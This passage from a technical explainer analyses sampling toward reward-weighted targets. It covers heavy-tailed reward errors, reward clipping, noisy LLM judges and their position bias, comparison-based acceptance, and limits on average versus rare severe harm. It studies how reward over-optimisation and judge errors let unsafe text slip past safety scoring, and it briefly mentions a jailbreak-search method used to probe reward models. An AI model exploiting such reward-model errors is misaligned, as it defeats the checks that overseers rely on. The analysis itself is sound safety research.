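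The proof constructs a new policy by raising the probability that the reward exceeds a high threshold a to about c/a, for some constant c, while keeping relative probabilities on each side of the threshold the same. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds a with probability 1/a³, and take c = 1. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy's reward exceeds the threshold once in 1,000 responses. This raises the average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the base model. With a threshold of a million, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence falls to 0.000027 nats. If the base model's probability of exceeding a were e^(−a) instead, the same change would give a KL divergence of about 1 nat however high the threshold.

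These policies look almost identical to the base model but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues don't expect training to find exactly these policies. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both become very large, and the true value might then rise or fall.

If the reward is heavy-tailed, Metropolis–Hastings has no target distribution to sample from, because Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, is infinite for every β. A chain would keep moving to higher rewards without ever settling.

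### Finite text and clipped rewards

Real systems limit the length of a response, so there is always a highest reward. Z is therefore finite, the target exists, and no reward is strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward can still behave like a heavy-tailed one if it reaches large enough values. Suppose one response in a million gets the maximum reward of 100, and β is 1. Responses with rewards below 50 then have less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the target's probability in total. This makes the target useless, although the problem would rarely be apparent from a short chain.

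Clipping the reward at a maximum limits the damage, as the cap did in the worked example. If most text has a typical reward and a harmful region has base probability q, the region's odds under the target are at most about

q × exp((maximum reward − typical reward)/β).

With q at one in a million and β at 0.5, keeping the region's probability below one in 10,000 requires a maximum reward no more than 2.3 points above the typical reward. If the developer lowers β, they must lower the maximum too.

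Clipping at the bottom is more dangerous. If β is 1 and the reward can't fall more than 5 points below that of safe text, the target reduces the odds of an unsafe response by a factor of at most 148. A mildly rude answer and instructions for building a weapon might then get the same penalty. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point with a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if its developer clipped its rewards.

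### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light tails. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper bound, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. They prove similar results for a simpler kind of optimisation that accepts only responses with a reward above a threshold.

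The independence assumption matters a lot. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a standard bell curve. The reward model is exactly right for very good and very bad responses, but it adds random errors, with an average of zero and a larger spread, to responses whose true value is between −1 and 1. A reward of 8 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted responses levels off at 1 (the paper gives 0), although much better responses exist.

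The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails, so they suspect that this kind of dependence explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa's team scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens with a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts from Llama-7B-chat. The rewards roughly followed a bell curve, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

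They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, using a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward, far too little to justify the resulting KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama.

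This is good evidence that these two models don't have the extreme errors the theorem requires, but it is much weaker evidence about rare unsafe text. In the worked example with the mistaken score, an error of 1.84 points on one response in a million was enough to ruin the target at β = 0.1. A test with 16,000 samples would have less than a 2% chance of including that region, and even then an error of that size would be hard to notice. The tests also measured the whole reward, since nobody could observe the error on its own.

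### Scores that change from one call to the next

Many developers use a language model to score safety, and if that model samples its answers, it can give the same response a different score each time. The obvious implementation rescores both the current and the candidate response at every step, which changes the target distribution.

Suppose a safe and an unsafe response are equally likely under the base model. The judge always gives the unsafe one a score of 0.1, but gives the safe one 1 half the time and 0.1 the other half, for an average of 0.55. Under the target defined by the average scores, the unsafe response has probability 0.1/0.65, or 15%. With independent proposals and new scores at every step, the chain always accepts a move from unsafe to safe. It accepts a move from safe to unsafe with probability 0.55, because each step rescores the safe response and a single low score is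 enough for the move to be accepted. The chain therefore returns the unsafe response 35% of the time.

The remedy is to keep the score that the current response received when the chain accepted it, and to ask the judge only about the candidate. Statisticians call this the pseudo-marginal method. To see why it works, treat the response y and its noisy score w as one combined state, and let g(w|y) be the probability that the judge gives y the score w. The combined target is proportional to

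p(y|x) × g(w|y) × w.

Summing over w replaces the last two factors with the average score, so y has exactly the intended distribution if the noisy score equals s(y) on average. When the chain proposes y′ with a new score w′, the factors g in the target and the proposal cancel, so the acceptance ratio is the ordinary one with w and w′ in place of the true scores. In the example above, this brings the unsafe rate back to 15%.

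With this method, the chain can stay on an unsafe response for a long time if that response receives a very high score by luck. Averaging several scores for each candidate reduces this problem without changing the target.

The noisy score also has to be unbiased for s, and an unbiased reward doesn't guarantee that. If the judge's rewards have random errors with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(r/β) is too large by a factor of

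exp(σ²/(2β²)).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, this factor is 7.4. With β = 0.2, it is about 270,000. If the judge's scores vary little for ordinary answers but widely for strange or borderline ones, the target will strongly favour those. Averaging 25 rewards before taking the exponential reduces the factor at β = 0.2 to about 1.6.

Random mistakes are also easier to fix than systematic ones. If a judge passes each unsafe response once in 1,000 attempts and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three votes lowers that rate to about three in a million. More votes don't lower the rate if the judge always passes the same one in 1,000 unsafe responses.

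### Accepting by comparison

Comparing two responses is often easier for people and models than scoring each one. A Metropolis–Hastings chain can use such comparisons directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, a judge prefers y′ to y with probability s(y′)/(s(y) + s(y′)). If the base model generates each candidate from scratch, this is the acceptance probability in Barker's rule, the alternative that Hastings considered. The chain can therefore use one judgment per candidate, move if the judge prefers the candidate, and target p times s without computing a score.

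*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses this construction to study the preferences of vision-language models. The sampler changes one setting of a generator at a time, shows the model the old and new outputs in random order, and treats the model's choice as one acceptance step. The randomness in the model's judgment is harmless here because it supplies the random choice that the acceptance rule needs.

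The drawback is that the target's strictness now depends on the judge's consistency. If a judge prefers a safe response to an unsafe one 99% of the time, the odds of unsafe text fall by a factor of 99. On the ordinary prompt, this lowers the unsafe rate from 1% to about 0.01%. To make the target stricter, the chain can accept a candidate only if it wins all of k independent comparisons. The acceptance probabilities of a move and its reverse then have the ratio (s(y′)/s(y))^k, so the target becomes p times s^k. With k = 2, the unsafe rate falls to about 0.0001%, but the chain accepts a quarter of moves between equally good responses instead of half.

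Real judges don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that language models systematically favour a response because of its position in the prompt and that their preferences can be logically inconsistent. Showing the responses in random order removes the advantage of one position, but some error remains. Suppose a judge would prefer safe text at odds of 99 to 1, but appearing first multiplies a response's odds by e², or 7.4, and appearing second divides them by the same factor. Averaged over both orders, the judge's preference for safe text is only 27 to 1, so the target contains almost four times as much unsafe text as it should.

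If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. The chain may still converge, but to a distribution that nobody specified, as happens with the masked models whose predictions are inconsistent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) builds a chain from pairwise preferences and defines the desired distribution as the one it converges to. When the preferences are nearly consistent with a single score, that distribution is close to the RLHF solution for that score.

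### Average harm and rare severe harm

Even an accurate score can lead to the wrong target if the developer sets its strength by the wrong measure. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA), which limits average harm, combines its helpfulness reward r and harm cost c into r − wc, where the weight w is zero or more. The corresponding target is

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × exp((r(y) − w c(y))/β).

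Raising w can only lower the average cost under this target, so LARA can find the smallest weight that meets the limit by binary search. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B when best-of-20 selects responses by the combined score. Lower costs mean less harm.

| Limit on average cost | Weight w | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
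| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

The method met every limit down to −4.50 and identified −5.00 as impossible to meet. The last step in the table requires ten times the weight for a small gain, because the base model produces few responses with lower costs. The limits held even though best-of-n does not sample from the exponential target that the theory describes, which is also a useful empirical result. A converged Metropolis–Hastings chain would match the theory more directly.

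The paper's guarantee for the binary search is too weak to use, because bringing just one of its error terms below 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt, even if β is 1 and the rewards, costs and weight never exceed 1 in size.

On 1,024 test prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails, separate reward and cost models rated best-of-n with the calibrated weight as more helpful than the fine-tuning method SafeDPO and similarly harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of limit, did best overall. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed when the weight went from 0 to 0.6 to 2.0. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This explanation may be right, but the reward and cost models come from the same research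 group as the training data, so they could share some of the errors in LARA's own scores.

Meeting the limit is weak evidence against rare severe harm. With the limit at −4.00, the average cost was −4.13, or 0.13 below the limit. If a severely harmful response has a cost of 10, the system could return one 0.9% of the time and still meet the limit. The average also covers all prompts, so if one prompt in 1,000 were hostile and the system always complied with it, the average would rise by only 0.014.

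The exponential score penalises severe harm heavily when the cost model assigns it a high cost. With w = 0.6 and β = 1, if one response's cost is 14 higher than another's, the score reduces its relative odds by a factor of about 4,400. The dangers are severe harm that the cost model scores too low, and prompts where nearly everything the base model writes is harmful.

The paper cites related work that constrains the whole distribution of costs. A simple alternative is to limit the probability that the cost exceeds some severe level. The same mathematics applies if c is 1 for severe responses and 0 for all others, so the target multiplies the odds of every severe response by exp(−w/β). Reducing their odds by a factor of 1,000 requires a w of 6.9β.

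Choosing w to meet such a limit is much harder than choosing it to meet a limit on average cost. A few hundred responses can estimate an average cost fairly well, but by the 3/n rule, confirming that fewer than one in a million responses are severe takes about three million samples from the final system with no severe responses among them.
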